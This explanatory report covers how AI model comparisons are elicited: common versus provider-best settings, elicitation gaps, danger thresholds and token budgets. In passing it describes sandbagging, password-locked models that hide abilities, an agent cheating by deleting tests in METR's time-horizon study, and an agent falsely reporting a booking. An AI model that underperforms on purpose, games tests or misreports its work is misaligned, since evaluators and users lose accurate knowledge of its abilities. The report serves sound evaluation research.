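# Fair elicitation in AI model comparisons: equal resources or each provider's best settings

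## What a model's score measures and two ways to compare scores

In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Companies, governments and independent evaluators compare AI models by giving them the same tasks and counting the successes. That count depends on the model, but also on the wording of the instructions, the tools and software around the model, and how much work the tester lets the model do. These conditions help some models more than others, so anyone comparing two models has to decide which conditions to hold equal.

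An evaluator can test every model under identical conditions, which keeps the experiment controlled but may leave some models scoring well below their ability. Or the evaluator can run each model the way its developer recommends. This may show more of what each model can do, but the score then reflects the developer's engineering as well as the model's ability. The choice can change scores substantially. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7% on its ARC-AGI-3 test with provider-neutral software, and 99.9% with software that uses context-management features OpenAI designed.

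There are no settled rules. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Six months later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published shared guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) bases the choice between the two approaches on what the evaluator wants to learn.

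### One task, from prompt to score

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers usually charge by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, its earlier replies and any files it has read.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how a test runs with a small example. The task is to repair a program that lets visitors log in with an empty password field. The tester writes a prompt that describes the fault and lists the available tools, such as tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. Software sends this prompt to the model, which makes one model call. The model has no direct access to the files, so it returns text that may include a request to read the file that handles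 logins. The software adds that file's contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The next reply may request an edit, which the software carries out. The loop continues until the model replies that the job is finished or the run reaches a limit.

The software in this loop is called the scaffold, or the "harness" by some evaluators. Besides carrying messages, it determines which tools exist, how the model must phrase requests for them, and what happens to old material when the conversation outgrows the context window. The limit is called the inference budget, a cap on the tokens, money, time or number of actions the model may use on the task.

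In the login task, the grader then runs tests that submit an empty password and a missing one, and the repair passes only if the code rejects both. The model's own report of success does not affect the result. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers usually run several and average the results, because the same model can succeed on one trial and fail on the next. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, warned in an example protocol that success rates can vary a lot between runs of the same agent on the same task, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. The score is the average over all trials and tasks.

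Before any of this, the tester also has to choose a reasoning effort and, for open-weight models, a hosting company. Many current models produce private reasoning before they answer, and reasoning effort is the provider's setting for how much of it they produce. Higher effort generally raises scores and costs more. "High" effort at one provider can mean quite a different amount of work from "high" effort at another. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Many hosting companies may offer the same open-weight model, with different limits on how much it can read or write.

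A failure on the login task may therefore mean that the model cannot repair logins, but it may also mean that the scaffold showed only the first part of a long file and the fault was further down, or that the budget ran out one edit too early. According to Anthropic's guide, evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

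### Equal resources, or each provider's best

Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's abilities after training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, taking the best of several answers, adding a scaffold, or having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A tester who skips them may measure something like the previous generation's performance.

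Under-elicitation is the mistake of testing a model under settings that leave its score well below what it could reach. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for elicitation only to the level that the test's purpose requires, which may be below the model's maximum. Someone who wants to know how a model behaves for ordinary customers should test it roughly as those customers use it.

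Under resource-equivalent settings, every model gets the same budget, prompt, tools and software. Under provider-optimised settings, each model gets the settings that its developer recommends or uses in its own products. For the login task, the first approach would run Claude and a rival model in the same plain scaffold, with the same three tools and the same number of tokens. The second would run Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and the rival in its developer's equivalent.

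Both approaches require the same grading for every model, because scores can't be fairly compared if one model is graded more strictly. The network's guidance says that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same across models, and allows discretion only over how the models produce their answers.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research institute Epoch AI, recommends that people use a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find the limit of current capability. It also warns that tailoring the scaffold to each model risks tuning to the test. Epoch runs its in-house tests with consistent, documented settings across models. For its index of overall capability, however, it takes each model's highest score on each benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) across settings such as reasoning effort and host, to capture the upper end of what the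 model can do. A forum proposal, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, suggests that outside auditors run a company's preferred setup alongside a standardised one and publish both results.

Epoch's highest-score rule adds a third basis for comparison, the best settings found. The provider's settings are one candidate, but they may not score highest. A developer may recommend settings that are cheap or fast, and an outside team may find settings that score higher.

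### Why a score is normally a lower bound

Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure is. If a model repairs a broken login, it can do so at least some of the time under those settings. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. So a score normally shows that the model can do at least this well under some settings, but not how much better it might do under others.

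In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a given round of elicitation was the best possible. More thorough testing does not solve this problem, since testers still have no way to know when to stop. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (October 2026) makes a similar argument, describing the claim that a model cannot do something as "only as good as the effort spent asking".

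There is evidence that a score can understate what a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* notes numerous cases in which people elicited previously hidden capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. Its own experiments use models deliberately trained to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. Without the password, such a model scores low even though it has the ability, but ordinary models have no password, and their hidden abilities may be fewer or easier to find. A limit on output can also lower a score, even when no ability is hidden. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far 205 models could count, and marks some results as lower bounds because the output limit ended the test before the model made a counting error. Grading can also understate ability. Anthropic describes its Opus 4.5 model finding a loophole in an airline's policy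 that served the customer better than the expected solution, which the test recorded as a failure.

A failure that persists after a month of competent work on prompts, tools and training is better evidence of inability than a failure on the first try. Barnett and Thiergart's argument, read strictly, would seem to make every low score nearly worthless as reassurance, which looks too strong. METR relied on the value of sustained effort in its protocol from the same year. It judged elicitation by whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result, and it was willing to say that a model with a very low score was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, provided that the threshold left a wide margin. But nobody can tell from a score alone how good the elicitation was, because forty per cent looks the same in a table whether it followed a month's work or an afternoon's.

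A score can also overstate ability, in which case it is not a lower bound, and the most awkward cause at present is cheating. An agent with the login task might delete the test that submits an empty password, and a careless grader would record a pass. METR (2026) found a severe case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when estimating its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual rule, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

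Leaked answers are the second exception. If the test questions or their solutions were in the training data, or the model can find them online during the test, a high score may show only memory or a successful search.

The third is tuning on the test. If a tester adjusts the prompt until the test tasks succeed, the gain may vanish on new tasks. Testers can avoid this by tuning on a development set, a group of tasks kept separate from those used for the final score. In its guidance, the network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. METR also cautions that testers who follow its elicitation guidelines can overestimate a model if they excuse real failures as problems with the setup. Because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions, Epoch rescales those scores so that guessing counts as zero.

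### The arithmetic of a comparison

Those exceptions aside, suppose an evaluator has shown that model A can score at least 60 and model B at least 55. These lower bounds don't establish which model is better, because B's highest possible score could be 56 or 90. The difference between the lower bounds doesn't limit the difference between the models' highest possible scores. To compare the models, the evaluator also needs to know how far each score is below the highest that model could reach.

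Write S(m, s) for the score of model m under settings s. The elicitation gap of a model is the amount it gains when the tester moves from the common settings to the best settings found for it:

gap(m) = S(m, best settings found for m) − S(m, common settings)

Each model's best score is then its common-settings score plus its gap. Subtract B's best score from A's, and the terms sort themselves into two differences:

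A's lead under own best settings = A's lead under common settings + (gap(A) − gap(B))

An invented example shows how much the last term can do.

| | Common settings | Own best settings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Model B | 55 | 72 | 17 |
| A minus B | +5 | −8 | −13 |

Model A leads model B by 5 points when both run under common settings. When each runs under its own best settings, A gains 4 points and B gains 17, so A trails by 8 (5 + 4 − 17 = −8). The numbers in both comparisons are correct, but the first doesn't show how much more B gains from better settings.

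If better settings instead add 10 points to each model, A moves to 70, B moves to 65, and the lead is still 5. The common settings badly understated both models' scores but did not distort the comparison. Distortion comes from a model-by-setting interaction, in which a change of settings raises one model's score more than the other's. Without an interaction, the two gaps are equal, the last term is zero, and resource-equivalent settings give the same lead as the best settings would.

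An interaction can also be too small to change the order. In the example, B overtakes A only if its gap exceeds A's by more than the 5-point lead. Some interactions arise only because scores are percentages. Suppose a better scaffold halves every model's failures. A model at 90% rises to 95% and a model at 60% rises to 80%, so the lead shrinks from 30 points to 15. The order stays the same because the model with fewer failures still has fewer after both are halved.

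A report of large elicitation effects does not by itself discredit a ranking, because the ranking depends on whether those effects differ from one model to another. *Frontier Lag* cites 2024 work by METR in which differences in elicitation moved results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did. That finding is about the size of the effects. Testing a single model, however thoroughly, cannot show whether they differ between models.

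Some evidence suggests that the same change in settings affects models differently, but it is not conclusive. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. These figures are maxima, however, and the same change of scaffold may not have helped both models. If one change produced both effects, and the figures are percentage points, one model's lead over the other would change by 4 points if both scores moved in the same direction and by 26 if they moved in opposite directions. The wording of questions may also affect models differently. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) finds that models nearly tied under a single wording can differ in how reliably they answer when the wording varies.

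The formula's weak point is the word "found". A tester who tries twenty configurations for B and two for A will probably report a larger gap for B, whatever the models are like. Chance adds to this, because the highest of twenty noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. The estimated difference between gaps therefore reflects both the models and how hard the tester searched for good configurations for each.

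## Choosing the comparison that fits the question

"Model A is better than model B" can mean several things, and an evaluator has to pick one before choosing settings. A researcher may mean that A's training produced a more capable model. A company choosing a coding assistant means that A's product will get more of its work done. A safety official wants to know whether either model could help somebody build a weapon, and may not care which is better. The international network's guidance ties the choice of settings to the evaluator's purpose, and the table applies this to five common purposes.

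| What the comparison should show | Settings that fit |
|---|---|
| How two models differ, other things equal | The same settings for both, after a check that each model can work under them |
| Which product a buyer should choose | The settings the buyer will use |
| Whether a model crosses a danger threshold | The strongest settings a capable misuser could put together |
| How far models have improved over several years | The same settings for every year, with older models run again whenever the settings change |
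| How far one group of developers trails another | The best settings found for each model, after equal effort on both sides |

### Isolating differences between models

To attribute a difference in scores to the models themselves, experimenters would ordinarily hold everything else constant. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe taking this approach with Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 tests that they maintain and that the UK's AI Security Institute helped to create. They compare models on "unelicited" responses, meaning that nobody works on prompts or scaffolds to raise a particular model's score. They chose consistency because, they argue, the best techniques vary from model to model and there are far too many to try them all. They concede that unelicited results "may inadvertently benefit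 certain models over others due to inherent prompt biases".

Even the plainest test has a prompt, an answer format and an interface that somebody chose, and these may resemble the conditions under which one provider trained its model. Epoch AI gives the example of ChatCompletions, OpenAI's format for sending prompts to a model. Most other providers also accept it, so it is a convenient common choice for testers. But only some of Anthropic's features work through it, and the developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between ChatCompletions and its own interface on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Even OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its alternative to ChatCompletions, the Responses interface. MiniMax and OpenAI produced these figures themselves, and both have a reason to promote their interfaces.

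Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how a change of scoring method affected three models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first method, the model writes an answer and software picks out the letter. In the second, software reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter at the first position of its reply, which works only if the letter belongs there. Switching between these methods moved the score of Qwen3-14B by 56 points, Llama-3.1-8B by 12.6 and Mistral-7B by 1.6. An evaluator who used the second method for all three would have treated them identically, but Qwen would have scored near the level of guessing. This is an extreme case involving small models and a method that didn't suit Qwen. Three methods that did suit it gave scores within 2 points of one another.

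A common setting supports a claim about the models only if each model can work under it. Verma recommends inspecting a small sample of outputs by hand whenever testers add a new model family to the comparison. Testers who do this will sometimes have to repair the setup for one model, and they will have to judge whether a change counts as repair or tuning.

Even a well-run controlled test supports only a conclusion about two finished models under one prompt, which is less than people sometimes claim. Verma calls a test with identical prompts a "controlled common-prompt comparison" and warns that it does not show that a model's architecture, its internal design, caused the difference. The models may also differ in training data, size and much else.

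### Choosing a product

Verma's alternative is an operational comparison, in which each model gets its native template, the message format its developer built it to use. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction between comparing models, for which it recommends a standard scaffold, and finding the limit of current ability, for which it recommends leading products. It considers a scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, a simple open coding agent, "usually enough" for comparing models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model makes direct comparison difficult.

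A buyer can accept that difficulty. Someone who will use Claude inside Claude Code is buying the model and the scaffold together, and has little use for a score from a scaffold they won't use. But buyers don't always use the provider's settings. A firm that plans to build its own software around a model should test the candidates in that software, at the price and speed it can accept, so even a product comparison can use common settings.

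Trouble starts when someone reads a product comparison as a ranking of models. Suppose that model A scores 70 in its developer's software, a, and model B scores 62 in its own developer's software, b. The 8-point lead splits into a part due to the models and a part due to the software:

S(A, a) − S(B, b) = [S(A, a) − S(B, a)] + [S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models when both run in A's software, a. The second is what B would gain by moving from its own software to A's. Both depend on S(B, a), the score of B in A's software, which a product comparison never measures. If that score is 68, the models account for 2 points of the lead and the software for 6. If it is 55, model A leads by 15 points in the same software, and B's own software recovers 7 of those points. The two published scores are consistent with both cases. A tester could measure S(B, a) by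 running B in A's software, if the product accepts a rival's model. Using S(A, b) to split the lead instead may give a different answer when the models respond differently to the software.

### Judging whether a model crosses a danger threshold

A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger protection. Whether a model has reached it depends on what people could get the model to do, and someone determined to misuse it will not stick to the settings used in a published benchmark.

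The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

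Developers who sign the code's safety chapter promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in their risk evaluations. They undertake to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. The code lists what they might adapt, including the amount of computation the model may use while answering, the scaffold, the tools, the prompts and fine-tuning (further training of the model). It sets two minimum standards. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the relevant risk scenario, and they must match the way people are likely to use the model, for instance with an equivalent scaffold. A developer that tests only in its own product may therefore meet the second standard but not the first.

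These duties take a lot of work. Evaluation teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions, and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods. An outside evaluator who runs ten models through one scaffold does much less work, for a different purpose.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has a similar aim. OpenAI tries to approximate the full capability an adversary could extract from a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds. Testing should reflect the access people will have, so if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its testers should also try fine-tuning. The company treats each round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than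 a ceiling". If a model may be sandbagging, the framework calls for elicitation that overcomes it or a conservative upper estimate of the model's capability. OpenAI introduced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI still used the framework in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, to place GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on what the model could do "with the right tools and access".

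Anthropic defines its thresholds by what people could achieve with a model. One threshold in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of a scarce, world-leading specialist. The comparison is between people with the model and people without it, or with only the best models of 2023. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

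Testing models under equal settings does not answer such questions. Suppose that, in the previous section's invented example, a model needs stronger protection once it scores 70. Under common settings, A scores 60 and B scores 55, so neither reaches the threshold and A looks closer to it. Under their own best settings, A scores 64 and B scores 72, so B is the model that needs stronger protection.

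Evaluators may also have to count successes differently for different questions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checks eight developers' published reports against the EU code's elicitation duties. One entry records weapons-related tests with "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. That makes sense for an attacker who can try again, but in a test meant for buyers it would make an unreliable model look better than it is.

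Safety rules sometimes compare models with each other, and identical settings are less suitable for this than they may seem. Under the European Commission's code, a developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The code's definition of a similarly safe model doesn't specify whether the two must be tested under the same settings. If they are, and the new model gains more from better elicitation, it could pass the comparison and still be more dangerous. The code calls for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error and missing information, but the margin protects people only if it exceeds the difference between the two models' elicitation gaps. Testing the new model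 under the best settings found would be safer.

Competitors' models can also affect these decisions. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Anthropic promises to describe how its models compare with competitors' if it justifies a release partly by arguing that its models add little to existing risk. A developer making that argument benefits when its own model looks weak and the rival's looks strong, so outsiders should want to know how hard it tried to get the best performance from each.

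### Tracking progress and estimating how far a group trails

In a comparison over several years, fixed settings prevent a change in the test from being mistaken for a change in the models, but they can become unsuitable as models change. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with replies limited to 256 tokens, and it got 51.55% right. In a separate run with the model's thinking mode on and the same total limit, accuracy was 8.4%, because the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning before reaching an answer. A tester who had fixed that limit when models gave short answers would have recorded the introduction of reasoning as a decline in ability.

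The alternative is to give each year's models the best software of that year. This records what people could do with AI at the time, but it mixes gains from better models with gains from better software. As with products, running the old model in the new software shows how much of the gain came from the software, if the old model is still available. When an evaluator has to change the settings, running a few older models under both the old and new settings makes it possible to compare results from before and after the change.

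Lag is the time between when the leading group first reaches a given level and when the trailing group does. Evaluators may use it to compare countries, or open-weight developers with closed ones. If progress is steady, the lag in years is roughly the difference in scores divided by the leaders' yearly gain, so an error in the difference causes an error in the lag. For example, if the leaders gain 12 points a year and the best trailing model scores 9 points lower under common settings, the estimated lag is nine months. If using each model's best settings raises the trailing model's score by 6 points more than the leader's, the difference falls to 3 points and the estimated lag to three months.

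Such errors could exaggerate or understate the trailing group's lag. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so a poor common scaffold could hurt the trailing group more and exaggerate its lag. Epoch also found that hosting companies served the newer open-weight model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which could make a new release look weaker than it is. But the leaders may depend more on their own software, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, in which case common settings would understate the lag. An evaluator who wants to know what each group's systems can do should therefore search equally hard for good settings for both groups. There is more reason to keep common settings when the question is which group trains better models.

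### Reporting both, or choosing from a fixed menu

An evaluator who serves several kinds of reader can run both tests and publish both results, as ARC Prize did for Astra. If the models rank the same under common settings and under their providers' settings, the order doesn't depend on that choice. If the order changes, readers can use the result that fits their purpose. Running both tests roughly doubles the work, and it doesn't show what caused any change, because a provider's settings may alter the prompt, tools and memory at once.

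The other compromise is a fixed menu, a short list of configurations that the evaluator publishes in advance. It might include a plain scaffold, two well-known products and each provider's recommended setup. Each model runs under every configuration on a development set, and is then scored on fresh tasks using the configuration that worked best for it. This limits the search that Abbas and colleagues considered infeasible, and it gives every model the same number of tries, so a tester can't favour one by searching longer. But the menu can still favour one provider, just as a single common setting can. Testing ten models under five configurations also takes 50 preliminary runs. A menu is probably the better of the two compromises for estimating lag. It is a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because a misuser can try settings that the evaluator left off the list.

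## Setting the inference budget

Every configuration on such a menu needs a limit on the resources a model may use on each task. An evaluator who wants a controlled comparison will usually give every model the same limit. But models that use the same number of tokens may differ in cost and time, so the evaluator has to choose whether to equalize tokens, money or time before setting the limit.

### What an equal budget leaves unequal

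| What the evaluator holds equal | What can still differ between models |
|---|---|
| Tokens | How much text a token covers, how much computation it takes and what it costs |
| Weighted tokens | How much text a token covers, the size of the model and access to caching |
| Money | Prices, discounts and hosting companies |
| Time | Serving speed and traffic |
| Actions | The thinking and work behind each action |
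| Attempts | The length of each attempt |
| Memory and processors | How much of them a model's usual approach needs |

Tokens are a convenient unit because software can count them for any model. But each developer chooses its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same file might take 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,000 for another. Each token also takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. Some providers hide a model's reasoning and report only its length. If a tester counts only the visible output, a model with long hidden reasoning can use more tokens than the others under the same budget.

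Agent tests use far more tokens than the length of the conversation suggests, because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with every call. Suppose the first call sends 5,000 tokens and each later call sends 5,000 more than the one before. The 20th call sends 100,000 tokens, but by then the model has read 1.05 million in total, including 950,000 repeated from earlier calls. Many providers store the part they have already processed, which is known as caching, and charge less when the model reads it again.

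Weighted tokens take account of this by counting each kind of token at a different rate:

weighted tokens = a × new input + b × cached input + c × output

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses caps of 500,000 or a million weighted tokens in its agent tests. It defines the measure in Appendix A2 of its first evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With invented weights of 1 for new input, 0.1 for cached input and 5 for output, the 20-call run uses 100,000 + 95,000 + 100,000 = 295,000 weighted tokens. Without caching, all the input counts in full and the total is 1.15 million. A cap of 500,000 would therefore stop the uncached run during the thirteenth call but let the cached run finish, even though the model does the same work in both. Anyone reproducing a weighted cap needs to know the weights and whether the host cached the input.

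A budget in dollars suits a buyer, but a model's price per token depends partly on its provider's choices about hardware and serving, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. Artificial Analysis, which tracks the prices and speeds of models, finds that hosts of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1 differ in price by a factor of up to 13.3, so the same budget could buy one tester 13 times as many tokens as another. The scaffold also affects the cost. The *DeepSeek V3* page of HAL, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, lists two results for that earlier model on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research: 8.89% for $0.76 in one scaffold and 17.78% for $25.26 in another.

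A time limit penalises a model whose host is slow. A limit on actions doesn't account for how long the model thinks before each one, and token use doesn't rise in proportion to the number of actions. Evaluators usually run SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, with a limit of 50 to 250 turns, where a turn is one exchange between the model and the scaffold. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimate that 50 turns correspond to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns take about 34 times as many tokens, roughly as one would expect when each turn sends a longer conversation than the last.

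### Equal effort labels

Using the same reasoning-effort label for every model doesn't equalize any of these quantities, because providers define the levels differently. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and limited every model to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, though a model could use far fewer.

Token use can vary widely even between models from one developer. In version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, every task has the same eight-hour time limit. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A tester who relies on effort labels should at least record how many tokens each model used.

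Some developers already compare models at similar token use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as placing its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 "under similar token consumption". This is a better basis for comparison than a label, although Z.ai's tokens and Anthropic's are different units.

### Memory and processor limits

An agent that writes and runs programs works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with its own limits on memory and processing. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Gian Segato, 2026) reports the effect of varying these limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing for each task. Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six configurations, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The model scored 6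 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

The gain had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Failures of the test system fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, these failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes cannot explain all of that rise. The agent also had enough memory to install large software packages and run demanding tests, so it solved tasks it could not solve before.

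Memory limits can affect some models more than others. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, and under tight limits the sandbox runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. A strict limit favours the second approach, although a programmer on an ordinary computer could use either. Anthropic repeated the experiment on several of its own models and found that the effect went in the same direction but varied in size. It has not tested other companies' models rigorously. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

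Anthropic recommends setting two memory levels for each task: the amount the sandbox guarantees and a higher limit at which the system stops the run. The limit should allow brief spikes in memory use without raising scores beyond noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this test. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method to set the resources for version 4.0. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on leaderboards like Terminal-Bench's until evaluators publish and match these settings.

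### How scores change with the token budget

The number of tokens a model can use affects scores more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Their main experiment tested three successive releases from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with a cap of between 5 and 30 million tokens per run.

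All six models used the same simple scaffold. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary (compaction) so that the run could continue beyond the context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if three answers in a row were equivalent. The model learned whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and only that the software had saved its answer in the other half. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

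The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the budget in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
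| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. This meant a curve could never fall as the budget grew. In practice, somebody has to pick the right answer from among them. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it.

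AISI's separate post, *More compute, more capability*, gives a much larger figure for software. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two results are compatible because the typical budgets in the table already include most of that range. AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% is in percentage points or a relative increase, but either would be a large effect. The six models averaged about 66% on Terminal-Bench and 67% on SWE-Bench Pro at the largest budgets. A gain of 25 points would put their average at 1 million tokens near 42%, and a relative gain of 25% would put it near 53%.

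The remaining two benchmarks test cybersecurity, and their results come from earlier AISI work. One consists of 71 exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. Models released before November 2025 gained less from larger budgets than models released that month. AISI cautions that its results cover only cybersecurity, and that METR's work suggests such gains may not extend to all software tasks.

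On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and say the scaffold or the automated grader may explain the plateau. Nearly all their HealthBench runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so a higher token cap would have made almost no difference under those stopping rules.

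Scores also depend on how the token budget is divided among attempts. The researchers compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Using ten short runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and on Terminal-Bench Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who fixes the number of attempts as well as the total budget may therefore unintentionally favour older or newer models.

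### Why a cap can hide a difference between models

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Token use grew in proportion to human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

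A fixed token cap stops an agent on the longest tasks but leaves it enough tokens to finish the short ones. For example, AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company's network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If two models can both solve short tasks but only one can solve long ones, a low cap will make them look alike.

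Time horizons show the effect clearly because they depend on the longest tasks a model can do. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less reliable because, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

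The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. For leading models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget and a longer period, that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. As an illustration, a growth rate 60% higher than that would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

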